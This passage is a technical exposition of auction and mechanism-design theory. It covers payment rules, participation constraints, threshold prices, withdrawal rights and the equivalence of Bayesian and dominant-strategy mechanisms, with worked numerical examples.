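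The fourth rule is the plain threshold price. The winner pays the rival's report, and the loser pays nothing. The table compares all four rules for a bidder with value 0.8.

| Payment rule | Gain from the truth, rival 0.3 | Gain from the best report, rival 0.3 | Gain from the truth, rival 0.9 | Gain from the best report, rival 0.9 | EPIC | Ex-post IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay | 0.48 | 0.755 | −0.32 | 0.395 | no | no |
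| First price | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | no | yes |
| Second price plus side payment | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.40 | −0.40 | yes | no |
| Threshold price | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

### The part of the payment that a bidder cannot influence

The last two rules differ only in an amount that depends on the rival's report. Written as a payment, this amount is the negative of the lowest type's utility, $h_i(v_{-i})=-u_i(\underline v_i,v_{-i})$, and the designer can set it freely. The lowest type is always the worst off, so participation depends only on this term. If staying out is worth zero and types are independent, a truthful mechanism is ex-post IR exactly when $h_i\le 0$ against every profile of the others' reports, and interim IR exactly when $h_i$ is at most zero on average. The side payment has $h=v_j-\tfrac12$, where $v_j$ is the rival's report. This $h$ averages zero but is positive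 against half of all rivals.

Whenever the lowest type loses, $h_i$ is what a loser pays. If losers pay nothing, $h_i$ is zero and ex-post IR follows. If even the lowest type wins, its own value is the threshold, and paying that price leaves it with zero utility. Threshold prices also satisfy ex-post IR more directly, because a truthful winner reports its value and the threshold never exceeds a winning report.

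Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) give the general version for agents who may receive any quantity in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*. A truthful mechanism charges nothing to agents who get nothing exactly when the independent term, the part of an agent's payment that doesn't depend on their own bid, is zero. When that term is zero, the mechanism is also individually rational, and if all types are positive, it never pays an agent.

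Dütting, Fischer and colleagues (2012), in *Payment Rules through Discriminant-Based Classifiers*, remark that dominant-strategy truthfulness implies individual rationality as long as every agent can make some report that gets it an outcome worth zero. This also requires that the worthless outcome be free. A second-price auction with an independent term that charges every bidder a flat 0.1 is still DSIC, but each loser ends up 0.1 worse off. The mechanisms in the paper avoid this problem because they set the price of getting nothing to zero.

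With independent private values, a seller has little reason to keep a side payment $h_i$ that averages zero, since dropping it leaves every type's average payoff unchanged. Gershkov and colleagues obtain ex-post IR from interim IR in a similar way when the allocation rule must also change. If values are correlated, the average of $h_i$ depends on the agent's own type, and a seller can profit from side payments.

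### When thresholds do not keep people in

The argument above relies on four assumptions, any of which can fail: losers pay nothing, staying out is worth zero, the mechanism can compute the threshold, and the winner can pay it.

A seller can charge an entry fee instead of setting a reserve price. With the two uniform bidders, a second-price auction with no reserve and an entry fee of 1/4 raises the same expected revenue as one with a reserve of 1/2. A bidder with value 1/2 wins only if the rival stays out, which happens half the time, and then gets the item free. Its expected gain of 1/4 just covers the fee. Bidders with lower values stay out, so the item goes to the same bidder as under the reserve. The seller earns an average of 1/4 from fees and 1/6 from prices, for the same total of 5/12. But an entrant that loses the auction is 1/4 worse off, and an entrant that beats its rival by less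 than 1/4 also loses money. The decision to enter is not EPIC either, because a bidder with value 0.4 who knew that the rival was staying out would pay the fee, win the item for nothing and gain 0.15. Making the fee compulsory would restore truthfulness, since the fee would then be part of $h_i$, but bidders with low values would lose money even more often.

Staying out can also be worth more to higher types. Suppose two siblings inherit a house and each has the right to use it half the year. Staying out of an auction for the whole house is worth $v/2$ to a sibling who values the house at $v$. In a second-price auction run by an outsider who keeps the proceeds, a sibling with value 0.8 gains 0.1 against a rival at 0.7 but gives up a half share worth 0.4. Siblings also lose on average by taking part, because the expected gain of $v^2/2$ is less than $v/2$ for every type between 0 and 1.

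Checking the lowest type is no longer enough. If the rival reports $w$, a sibling loses the most when its own value is exactly $w$. Whether it wins at a price equal to its value or loses the auction, it gives up $w/2$ and gains nothing in return. To satisfy ex-post IR and keep the auction truthful, the auctioneer has to pay each sibling half of the other's report. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, that costs $0.15+0.4=0.55$, while the auction brings in 0.3. The shortfall is always half the gap between the two values, or 1/6 on average.

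The size of the outside option can therefore matter more than the stage at which one checks it. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) compares its own mechanisms, which guarantee participants a nonnegative payoff at every profile, with the 1987 model of Peter Cramton and colleagues, in which participants own shares from the start. The participation condition in the 1987 model holds only on average, but it guarantees participants larger payoffs.

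Thresholds can also be wrong, because finding one requires knowing what would have happened with a different report, and the designer often has to estimate that. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010), by Christopher Wilkens and Balasubramanian Sivan, gives the example of buying a route through a network, where the right price depends on travel times along paths that nobody used. If the true threshold is 0.30 and the estimate is 0.35, a winner with value 0.32 pays more than the item is worth to it and would rather have lost. If the estimate is 0.25, no truthful winner pays too much, but a bidder with value 0.28 loses and would have gained by reporting a higher value. An estimate that is too high therefore breaks both conditions, while one that is too low breaks only truthfulness.

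Dütting and colleagues measured how often agents pay more than their value when a computer learns the prices. They trained a classifier to predict whether an agent wins, in a form that gave each agent a price independent of its own report. For one item and two to six uniform bidders, 300 training examples were enough to get close to the second-price rule. Even so, in one configuration 7% of agents paid more than their value. The learned prices overcharged up to 26% of agents in auctions for bundles of goods with the value-maximizing allocation, even though exact truthful prices exist for that allocation and never overcharge.

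One simple remedy is to cut every price by a fixed amount, but this can create new reasons to lie. An agent who values a bundle at 5 and loses has no regrets if it would have had to pay 7. If the price falls by more than 2, the agent wishes it had reported a higher value. Another remedy takes the item back from any winner whose price exceeds its report. This guarantees ex-post IR and reduces the gains from lying, but wastes some items.

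Babaioff and colleagues avoid estimating the threshold at all. Their mechanism runs the allocation rule only once, which matters for online advertising, where a seller cannot go back and find out how many clicks a different advertisement would have received. Each bid stays as it is with probability $1-\mu$. Otherwise the mechanism replaces it with a randomly chosen lower bid. Every agent pays its full reported value for whatever it gets, and agents with replaced bids also receive a large refund that makes the average payment right. Take $\mu=0.1$ and a bidder with value 0.8 facing a threshold of 0.3:

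- About 90% of the time the bidder wins, pays 0.8 and gains nothing.
- About 6% of the time it wins with a lowered bid and receives the item plus 7.2 in cash.
- About 4% of the time the lowered bid loses, and the bidder pays nothing.

The bidder pays 0.298 on average, and no draw leaves it worse off than not taking part. But the mechanism is truthful only on average over its own lottery, and the seller must be able to pay out 7.2. A smaller $\mu$ changes the allocation less often but makes the refunds larger. Babaioff and colleagues report that Wilkens and Sivan proved this trade-off to be the best possible in the worst case.

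Finally, a winner may not have enough money to pay the threshold price, even though that price never exceeds its value for the item. Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.8 but has only 0.5. If it reports 0.8 and its rival reports 0.7, it wins at a price of 0.7, which it cannot pay. It does best to report 0.5, but then it loses to a rival who values the item at only 0.6. Payment rules that charge losers are even harder to enforce on bidders with limited funds, because the seller has no item to withhold from a loser who doesn't pay.

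### What ex-post participation costs with one buyer

With a single buyer who already knows its value, interim and ex-post participation are equivalent because there are no rivals to average over. They differ when the buyer signs before learning its value. *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah, 2016) uses the example of an airline selling to an executive who may or may not have a client meeting next week. Both know only the distribution of the flight's value to the executive.

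The airline can sell the ticket today at its expected value, which the executive is just willing to pay, and capture the entire surplus. If the executive must never end up worse off, the airline does best to wait until next week and post the monopoly price. For a value uniform on $[0,1]$, revenue falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Total surplus falls from 1/2 to 3/8, because an executive who values the flight at less than 1/2 no longer buys it.

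The gap can be arbitrarily large. Ashlagi and colleagues use a distribution in which the value exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$, up to a cap. Every price from 1 to the cap earns 1 on average, but the expected value is 1 plus the natural logarithm of the cap. With a cap of 100, the seller earns 5.6 by selling early and 1 by waiting.

Selling repeatedly recovers some of the loss. In an example that Ashlagi and colleagues take from Papadimitriou and others, the buyer knows this week's value and will learn next week's later. This week's value is capped at $n$. Next week's is capped at $e^n$ and has an expected value of $n+1$. The buyer names a price $b$, gets this week's item for $b$, and gets next week's item free with probability $b/(n+1)$. That chance is worth exactly $b$, so the buyer has no reason to understate its value, and it never pays more than an item is worth to it in either week.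 For $n=20$, the seller earns about 4 instead of the 2 it would earn by charging the monopoly price each week. If taking part only has to be worthwhile for the buyer on average, the seller can earn 22 by charging the monopoly price this week and selling next week's item in advance for 21.

In practice, buyers often know something about their value when they sign. Shoppers who order clothes online know roughly how much they will like them, and learn the rest when the parcel arrives. Krähmer and Strausz (2014), in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, study this case because a 2011 European Union directive gives online shoppers two weeks to return goods for a full refund. In their model, the seller offers a menu of option contracts. Each has an up-front fee and an exercise price, which the buyer pays only if it keeps the item after learning its value.

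Their illustration can be worked out in numbers. The item costs the seller 1/4. Half of the buyers are cautious, with a value uniform on $[0,1]$. The other half are optimistic. Their value is below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so their expected value is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for cautious buyers.

| | Binding contracts | Right to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to optimistic buyers | fee 0.339, then price 0.25 | price 0.651 |
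| Offer to cautious buyers | fee 0.125, then price 0.50 | price 0.651 |
| Seller's average profit | 0.294 | 0.186 |
| Buyers' average gain | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| Total surplus | 0.336 | 0.270 |

The seller loses 37% of its profit, and buyers gain less than half of that amount. With binding contracts, cautious buyers break even on average, but five times in eight they end up worse off because the item turns out to be worth less than the 0.625 they pay in total if they keep it.

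When buyers have the right to withdraw, the seller can do no better than a single price. A buyer whose value turns out to equal the exercise price gains nothing by keeping the item, so any positive fee would leave that buyer worse off than withdrawing. Fees therefore cannot be positive. The seller can replace any menu with just the contract that has the lowest exercise price covering the seller's cost, and set its fee to zero. Buyers then keep the item in more of the cases where it is worth more to them than it costs to make, so surplus does not fall. No buyer gains more than before, because each could already have chosen that contract on terms at least as good. The seller's profit is the surplus minus the buyers' gains, so it does not fall either. Krähmer and Strausz need extra conditions on the distributions to extend the result to contracts with lotteries. The first version of their paper,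 *The Benefits of Sequential Screening* (2011), attributes the seller's gain from binding contracts to weaker participation conditions, not weaker incentive conditions.

The right to withdraw can instead raise total surplus. If optimistic buyers are almost sure to value the item highly, a seller with binding contracts sets a very high exercise price for cautious buyers to keep optimistic buyers from choosing the cheaper option. When an optimistic buyer's value is below $x$ with probability $x^{21}$, this exercise price is 0.94. With a right to withdraw, everyone faces a price of 0.85, and total surplus rises slightly. Krähmer and Strausz also point out that buyers as a group can lose from the right to withdraw, since the single price may exclude more of them. In their model, the seller never gains from it, so a monopolist would not offer it voluntarily.

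Sellers can sometimes do without options. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) shows that a single nonrefundable price is optimal if buyers who expect to value the item more also tend to be more uncertain about its value in proportional terms. In the example above, the optimistic buyers are less uncertain, and the seller does better with two contracts.

Many real cases lie between a binding contract and a full refund, because the law or the buyer's bank balance limits how much a seller can keep. California forbids employers to demand a cash bond from applicants, and a supplier whose costs overrun can escape a contract through bankruptcy. Krähmer and Strausz show that the seller still offers a single price if the most the buyer can forfeit is small enough, which in the example means at most 0.061. Up to that amount, the seller adds a nonrefundable deposit to the price of 0.651. Once the seller can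 keep 0.339, the largest fee in the binding menu, the buyer's protection has no effect.

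## An item withheld when the bids are far apart: monotone only on average

In the last section, the item went to the higher bidder under all four payment rules. That allocation rule is pointwise monotone, so the seller could always switch to threshold prices. In this section, the higher bidder wins only if the two reports are at most $\beta$ apart, where $\beta$ is no more than 1/2, and otherwise the seller keeps the item. The two bidders' values are again independent and uniform on $[0,1]$.

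Gershkov and colleagues, who devised the example, suggest a use for such a rule. The bidders could be rival firms, and each firm's value could be the amount by which an innovation would cut its costs. A regulator may prefer to block the innovation if one firm would gain much more than the other, because that firm could drive its rival out of the market and become a monopolist.

### Truthful on average

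A bidder with value $v$ beats the rivals whose values lie below $v$ by no more than $\beta$. If $v$ is at least $\beta$, those rivals fill an interval of length $\beta$. If $v$ is smaller, they fill the interval from 0 to $v$. The average chance of winning is therefore

$$Q(v)=\min(v,\beta),$$

which never falls as $v$ rises. The rule is monotone on average, so some payments make it BIC. If the lowest type gets nothing, the payment formula gives an average payment of $\tfrac12\min(v,\beta)^2$, which the seller can collect by charging the winner half its report or half of $\beta$, whichever is less.

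When $\beta=0.2$, a bidder who raises its report from 0.4 to 0.8 no longer wins against rivals between 0.2 and 0.4 but now wins against those between 0.6 and 0.8, who are equally likely. A bidder who reports 0.2 or more wins with probability 0.2 and pays 0.1 when it wins. A bidder with value 0.8 therefore expects a payoff of $0.2\times(0.8-0.1)=0.14$ from reporting truthfully, and no other report gives it more.

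### No price works against a rival at 0.3

Suppose the bidder learns that the rival's value is 0.3. Only reports above 0.3 and up to 0.5 win. A bidder with value 0.8 loses by reporting truthfully, but by reporting 0.4 it would win at a price of 0.1 and gain 0.7.

Other payments cannot remove this temptation. Let $t(0.4)$ and $t(0.8)$ be what a bidder pays after each of these two reports when the rival is at 0.3. Type 0.4 wins by telling the truth and must not prefer to report 0.8 and lose:

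$$0.4-t(0.4)\ge -t(0.8),\quad\text{so}\quad t(0.4)-t(0.8)\le 0.4 .$$

Type 0.8 loses by telling the truth and must not prefer to report 0.4 and win:

$$-t(0.8)\ge 0.8-t(0.4),\quad\text{so}\quad t(0.4)-t(0.8)\ge 0.8 .$$

Against the same rival bid, the rule gives the item to a bidder who values it at 0.4 but not to one who values it at 0.8. For both to bid truthfully, winning would have to cost at most 0.4 more than losing and also at least 0.8 more, which is impossible.

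Reports still start to win at 0.3, but charging 0.3 does not make the rule truthful, because type 0.8 would report 0.4 and gain 0.5. A threshold price works only if every report above the threshold also wins. Here reports win only up to the rival's value plus 0.2, which is below 1 for 80% of rivals, so the problem is not rare.

### A replacement with the same averages

Gershkov and colleagues replace the rule with one that ignores the rival. Each bidder wins with probability

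$$q(v)=\min(v,\beta)$$

whatever the other reports. This is possible because $\beta$ is at most 1/2, so the two chances never add up to more than 1. A bidder's chance now equals its old average against every rival, and it never falls as the report rises, so the rule is pointwise monotone.

The payment formula gives $t(v)=\tfrac12\min(v,\beta)^2$ at every profile. If only winners pay, the price is again half the report, capped at $\beta/2$. With $\beta=0.2$, bidders with values 0.4 and 0.8 each win a fifth of the time and pay 0.1 when they win. A bidder with value 0.1 wins a tenth of the time and pays 0.05 on winning.

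A random price can also produce the same chances of winning and average payments. With probability 1/5, the seller offers the item to bidder 1 at a price drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.2. With probability 1/5, it makes such an offer to bidder 2, and otherwise it keeps the item. A bidder with value 0.8 accepts every offer and pays 0.1 on average, while a bidder with value 0.1 accepts half of them. No bidder's report affects the price, so truth-telling is optimal, and the bidders no longer compete.

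Each type has the same chance of winning and the same expected gain as before. The item still sells 36% of the time, and the seller still expects about 0.035. Expected surplus also stays at about 0.197, because it depends only on how often each type wins.

### What the replacement changes

The two rules allocate the item quite differently at particular value profiles. The original rule always gives the item to the higher bidder when the values are 0.4 and 0.3, and never sells it when they are 0.8 and 0.3. At both profiles, the replacement gives the item to each bidder 20% of the time, and the seller keeps it the remaining 60%.

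This makes the replacement useless to the regulator, who wanted to block the innovation exactly when the gap was large. About 63% of the replacement's sales happen at profiles where the gap exceeds 0.2.

Against every rival, a DSIC rule must give type 0.8 at least as high a chance of winning as type 0.4. If the two types also have the same average chance, their chances must be equal against almost every rival. So no DSIC rule with these averages can let 0.4 win and make 0.8 lose against rivals near 0.3, as the regulator's policy requires.

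Within that limit the designer still has some choice and doesn't need a lottery. Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction but cancels it if both bids are 0.2 or more. A bidder facing a rival bid below 0.2 wins by bidding more than the rival, and pays the rival's bid. A bidder facing a higher rival bid, or one of exactly 0.2, cannot win. This rule is pointwise monotone and has ordinary threshold prices, and a bidder with value $v$ again wins with average probability $\min(v,0.2)$. The table gives a bidder's chance of winning under all three rules.

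| Bidder's value | Rival's value | Original rule | Lottery | Second price, cancelled if both bids are 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 or 0.8 | average over all rivals | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The cancelled auction suits the regulator even less than the lottery does, since 78% of its sales happen when the gap exceeds 0.2. It is possible because the item can go to either bidder or stay with the seller. For a yes-or-no decision, a result in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) implies that a BIC mechanism has an equivalent DSIC mechanism without lotteries only if the two agree at every profile.

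### Keeping the allocation or keeping the averages

Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992), in *Dominant strategy implementation of bayesian incentive compatible allocation rules*, kept the allocation rule and looked for new payments that make truthful bidding a dominant strategy. If types are independent and the rule is pointwise monotone, such payments exist and leave every type's average utility unchanged. They come from the DSIC payment formula, with the lowest type's utility at every profile set to its average utility in the original mechanism. For example, the all-pay auction of the last section can become a second-price auction without any type gaining or losing on average. When the rule is not pointwise monotone, as with the item withheld when the bids are far apart, their approach generally fails.

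Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, let the allocation rule change as well, holding fixed only each type's average chance of winning and average payment. They proved that, for the sale of a single item with independent private values, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart with the same averages, whether or not the BIC mechanism is efficient or maximises revenue.

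Mookherjee and Reichelstein's approach suits a designer who cares about the allocation itself, as the regulator does. A seller interested only in average revenue can use Manelli and Vincent's result, and so has no reason to run a mechanism that depends on bidders' beliefs.

### The general theorem

Gershkov and colleagues extended the looser result from one item to any finite list of alternatives, such as which of several projects to build or how to divide several identical units. Agent $i$'s utility from alternative $k$ is

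$$a_i^k\,v_i+c_i^k-t_i ,$$

where $a_i^k$ and $c_i^k$ are known constants and $a_i^k$ is not negative. If the mechanism chooses alternative $k$ with probability $q^k(v)$, the agent's incentives depend on the weighted chance

$$x_i(v)=\sum_k a_i^k\,q^k(v).$$

For a single item, $a_i^k$ is 1 when agent $i$ wins and 0 otherwise, so $x_i$ is the chance of winning. The earlier theory applies with $x_i$ in place of $q_i$. Suitable payments make a rule DSIC if $x_i$ is pointwise monotone, and BIC if $x_i$ is monotone on average.

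The theorem has four assumptions:

- Types are independent of one another.
- Each agent's type is a single number.
- Values are private.
- Utility is linear in the type and in money.

Under these assumptions, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart that gives each type of each agent the same interim expected utility and generates the same expected social surplus. Requiring equal surplus ensures that matching the agents' utilities takes no extra money. Types can fill an interval or be discrete, whereas Manelli and Vincent assumed intervals.

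The equivalence can fail when an agent's value depends on the others' types, when types are correlated, or when an agent has several private numbers. Whitmeyer has since found exactly how far it extends for finite sets of types and prizes. It holds in every environment that one can build from them, whatever the number of agents and the probabilities of their types, if and only if the utility of a type $\tau$ from a prize $y$ has the form

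$$M(\tau)\,f(y)+m(\tau)+g(y).$$

Types may differ in how much they like all prizes, through $m$, and prizes may differ in how good they are for all types, through $g$. But types can differ in how they compare prizes only through the single number $M(\tau)$. Every utility function meets this condition when there are two types or two prizes, but almost none does when there are three of each. The linear form that Gershkov and colleagues assumed is therefore a substantive restriction.

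### Why the smallest sum of squares is monotone

The proof adapts a 1991 theorem by Gutmann and three co-authors. Suppose a function of several variables takes values between 0 and 1 and, for each variable, its average over the others never falls as that variable rises. Then there is a function with the same averages and bounds that never falls when any one variable rises and the others stay fixed.

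The hard part is keeping the probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, a project might go ahead for certain if two agents both report high, half the time if only one does, and never if neither does. If the reports are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the project's average chance is 3/4 when a given agent reports high and 1/4 when that agent reports low, and its overall chance is 1/2. Multiplying the two agents' averages and dividing by the overall chance gives a monotone formula with the right averages, but for two high reports its value is $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34\div\tfrac12=\tfrac98$, which is not a probability.

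Gershkov and colleagues instead look at all feasible rules that have the same average $x_i$ for every type and the same overall probability of each alternative. Among these they choose the rule with the smallest expected value of $\sum_i x_i(v)^2$.

The two-bidder lottery with values 4 and 8 shows how this works. It is the case $\varepsilon=0$ in the family of symmetric rules with the same averages,

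| A bidder's chance of winning | Rival reports low | Rival reports high |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder reports low | $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac14+\varepsilon$ |
| Bidder reports high | $\tfrac14+\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ |

for $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1/4. The sum of the four squares is 0.625 at either end and smallest, at 0.5625, when all the cells are equal. That happens at $\varepsilon=\tfrac18$, which gives the 3/8 in every cell. It is also the only monotone rule in the family. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, a higher report hurts against a low rival, and with a larger one it hurts against a high rival.

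The general argument is by contradiction. Suppose all types are equally likely and, under the rule with the smallest sum of squares, agent $i$ gets less with a high report than with a low one against some profile $A$ of the others' reports. Agent $i$'s average allocation doesn't fall as its report rises, so it must get more with the high report against some other profile $B$.

Now suppose we mix a small proportion of the high report's allocation at $A$ into the low report's, and the same proportion of the low report's into the high report's. We do the same at $B$, choosing the proportions so that the low report gains at $B$ what it loses at $A$. Agent $i$'s averages then stay the same. The other agents' averages also stay the same, because the two allocations at $A$ still have the same sum as before, as do the two at $B$. The new rule is feasible because mixtures of feasible lotteries are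 feasible. But moving two unequal numbers closer together while keeping their sum fixed lowers the sum of their squares, so the original rule did not have the smallest sum of squares.

The rest of the proof divides an interval of types into ever finer steps and handles unequal odds by replacing each type with its percentile. Any strictly convex function would work in place of the square, and a different choice can lead to a different replacement rule.

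For the item withheld when the bids are far apart, this construction gives the lottery. The sum of squares is smallest when a type's chance is spread evenly over all its rivals, which is feasible if $\beta$ is at most 1/2. For a larger $\beta$, two high bidders' chances would add up to more than 1, so the rule with the smallest sum must be different. The cancelled second-price auction, with the cut-off at $\beta$ instead of 0.2, works for any $\beta$ up to 1.

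### When bidders are still willing to take part

The theorem alone does not turn interim IR into ex-post IR. That again depends on how the lowest type's payment varies with the others' reports. Gershkov and colleagues make it proportional to the lowest type's chance. In the one-item case, if $T(\underline v)$ is its average payment in the original mechanism and $Q(\underline v)$ its average chance, it pays

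$$t(\underline v,v_{-i})=\frac{q(\underline v,v_{-i})}{Q(\underline v)}\,T(\underline v).$$

Its utility at each profile is then

$$\frac{q(\underline v,v_{-i})}{Q(\underline v)}\,\big(\underline v\,Q(\underline v)-T(\underline v)\big).$$

The bracket is the lowest type's average utility in the original mechanism, and the fraction is never negative. If the lowest type never wins, the fraction is set to 1, and that type gets its original average utility at every profile. Since the lowest type is always the worst off, the replacement is ex-post IR exactly when the original is interim IR.

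Suppose again that values are 4 or 8 with equal odds, and that the higher bidder wins, with a coin toss for ties. A low bidder pays 1 and a high bidder pays 5, win or lose. A low bidder wins a quarter of the time and breaks even on average, while a high bidder wins three quarters of the time and gains 1 on average. This auction is already DSIC, because whatever the rival reports, reporting high instead of low raises the chance of winning by 1/2 and the payment by 4. But a low bidder who meets a high rival pays 1 and gets nothing, and a high bidder who meets another high bidder pays 5 for a 1/2 chance of winning an item worth 8.

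| What a bidder pays | Rival is low | Rival is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bidder | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| High bidder | 6 | 4 | 5 |

These payments follow the formula and leave the allocation and the average payments unchanged. A low bidder's payoff is now zero against either rival, and a high bidder's is 2 against a low rival and zero against a high one. In a 2011 working paper, Goeree and Kushnir, two of the five authors, had charged the lowest type the same amount against every rival. That version also matches the average utilities, but here it would leave the payments at 1 and 5, and the low bidder would lose 1 against a high rival.

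### A bridge, a tunnel or neither

With one item, matching each type's average utility amounts to matching its average chance of winning, at least when types fill an interval. This is no longer true with three alternatives. In an example from Gershkov and colleagues, two residents are each equally likely to have a low or high type, and their town can build a tunnel, a bridge or neither. If the bridge's benefit rises half as fast with a resident's type as the tunnel's, the resident's incentives depend on the chance of the tunnel plus half the chance of the bridge.

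| | Both low | One low, one high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule: tunnel | 2.5% | 2.5% | 32.5% |
| Original rule: bridge | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Original rule: weighted chance | 25% | 5% | 35% |
| Replacement: tunnel | 7.5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Replacement: bridge | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| Replacement: weighted chance | 12.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |

Under the original rule, the weighted chance falls from 25% to 5% when one of two low residents reports high, so the rule is not pointwise monotone. It is monotone on average, because the average weighted chance is 15% for a low type and 20% for a high type. The replacement rule has the same two averages, and its weighted chance rises with each resident's report. Under both rules, the town builds the tunnel 10% of the time and the bridge 15% of the time, so average construction costs are the same.

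But a high type's average chance of seeing the tunnel built has halved, from 17.5% to 8.75%, while its chance of the bridge has risen from 5% to 22.5%. No DSIC rule could have kept the original chances for each project. A low type's average chance of the tunnel was 2.5%, so the chance when the types differ is at most 5%, even if two low residents never get one. A high type's average chance of the bridge was 5%, so the chance when the types differ is at most 10%. The weighted chance for differing types is then at most $5\%+\tfrac12\cdot10\%=10\%$. A DSIC rule needs at least 15% there, because a low type's weighted chance must average 15% and cannot be lower against a high neighbour than against a low one.

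Monotonicity applies to a resident's own report, not a neighbour's. But the averages are the same for both residents, so any rule that matches them must treat the two mixed profiles alike. The outcome when a low resident's neighbour is high is therefore the same as when a high resident's neighbour is low, and the latter cannot be worse for incentives than two low reports.

In the first version of *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation Revisited*, from February 2011, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2011) took a nearly identical case as evidence that the equivalence holds only in restrictive settings, and warned against discarding Bayesian mechanisms too quickly. By August, a referee had encouraged them to separate matching utilities from matching probabilities, and they noted that a DSIC mechanism can match the utilities in the same case.

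Which notion matters depends on the designer's goals. A designer who cares only about the two residents' average utilities has no reason to prefer either rule. But a town that also plans for future residents, and takes two high reports as a sign that they too will value a crossing highly, has reason to prefer the original rule. When both reports are high, the original builds the tunnel 32.5% of the time, and the replacement 2.5%.

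## A yes-or-no public decision taken without lotteries

The equivalence theorem of Gershkov and colleagues turns a BIC mechanism into a DSIC one, but the new rule often uses a lottery, and a town may not want to decide on a bridge that way. Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *Equivalence of Stochastic and Deterministic Mechanisms*, cite the textbook objection that only a long run of draws reveals whether someone has tampered with the odds. A town builds a given bridge only once, so its residents could not check the lottery this way. A replacement that is both deterministic and truthful ex post would be better.

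In the last section's example, the project goes ahead for certain if both residents report high, with probability 1/2 if only one does, and never if neither does. Each resident is equally likely to be high or low, so the project goes ahead with average probability 1/4 for a low resident and 3/4 for a high one. This rule is pointwise monotone, so suitable payments make it DSIC. All that remains is to remove the coin toss used when the reports differ.

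### Six rules without a lottery

With two types each, there are only six deterministic monotone rules.

| The town builds if | Resident 1's average chance (low, high) | Resident 2's average chance (low, high) |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| both are high | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| resident 1 is high | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| resident 2 is high | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| at least one is high | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
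| always | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

None of them gives 1/4 and 3/4. Dropping truthfulness would not help, because each resident faces only two equally likely neighbours. Without a lottery each outcome is 0 or 1, so the average of the two is 0, 1/2 or 1.

### The reports as the coin

There is more room if types are spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and "high" means at least 1/2. Suppose a high resident pays 1/4 in the lottery version and a low resident pays nothing. Reporting high then raises the chance of the project by 1/2 and costs 1/4, which is worthwhile exactly for residents who value the project at 1/2 or more.

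The town can replace the coin with the second decimal digits of the reports. If one report is low and the other high, it adds the two digits and builds if the sum is even. Reports of 0.31 and 0.84 give $1+4=5$, so the town does not build, while reports of 0.32 and 0.84 give $2+4=6$, so it does. Whatever a resident's own digit is, the neighbour's digit makes the sum even half the time. The average chances of building are therefore still 1/4 for a low report and 3/4 for a high one, and with the same payments the rule is BIC.

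The mechanism is not DSIC. A resident with value 0.31 who knows that the neighbour's value is 0.84 would report 0.32 and get the project for free. With this neighbour, each hundredth added to a low report flips the decision, so the rule is not monotone and no payments can make it truthful ex post.

The decision has to depend on both digits, because if only resident 2's digit counted, resident 2 would always report an even one. Chen and colleagues call the idea mutual purification, since the randomness in the other agents' types replaces each agent's lottery. It cannot work with a single agent, because there are no other agents' types to supply the randomness.

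Their theorem is much more general than the example. Agents may have several private numbers, and their values may depend on one another's types. The theorem assumes at least two agents, finitely many alternatives, and types that are independent and atomless, meaning that no single type has positive probability. An agent's utility from an alternative must be a finite sum of terms, each the product of a function of the agent's own type and a function of the others' types. Under these conditions, every mechanism that is BIC and interim IR has a deterministic counterpart that is also BIC and interim IR. The counterpart gives each type the same average chance of every alternative and the same average utility, and it produces the same expected surplus.

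The proof uses the set of all rules with the same averages as the original. If a rule in this set uses lotteries over a whole region of profiles, one can raise the chance of a yes in part of the region and lower it in the rest, roughly in a checkerboard pattern, without changing any average. The opposite change also preserves the averages, so the rule lies halfway between two others in the set. The set must contain rules that do not lie between any others, and these therefore use no lotteries. This proves that a deterministic rule exists but doesn't construct one, although Chen and colleagues give a method for constructing an approximate one.

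Payments at every profile can stay the same, so revenue does not change and the theorem also covers settings without money. But keeping the same payments can leave people worse off than if they had stayed out. In the digit rule, a high resident pays 1/4 even when the town does not build. Charging high residents 1/3 if the town builds, and nothing otherwise, keeps their average payment the same and never charges them more than their value. Chen and colleagues show that payments can always be adjusted to satisfy ex-post IR.

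A deterministic rule of this kind depends on residents reporting digits they have no reason to care about. If everybody rounded to the nearest tenth, every second digit would be 0 and the town would build whenever the reports differed. The average chances would then be 1/2 and 1. This is the same problem as in the two-type case, because rounding puts positive probability on single reports.

### Deterministic and truthful ex post

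No deterministic DSIC rule gives these averages, even with types spread over $[0,1]$. Under such a rule, the town builds if resident 2's report is above a threshold that depends on resident 1's report. Resident 1's average chance of getting the project is 1 minus that threshold, so the threshold must be 3/4 when resident 1 is low and 1/4 when resident 1 is high. The town then never builds when resident 2's value is below 1/4, builds half the time when it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and always builds when it is above 3/4. Resident 2's chances should instead be 1/4 and 3/4.

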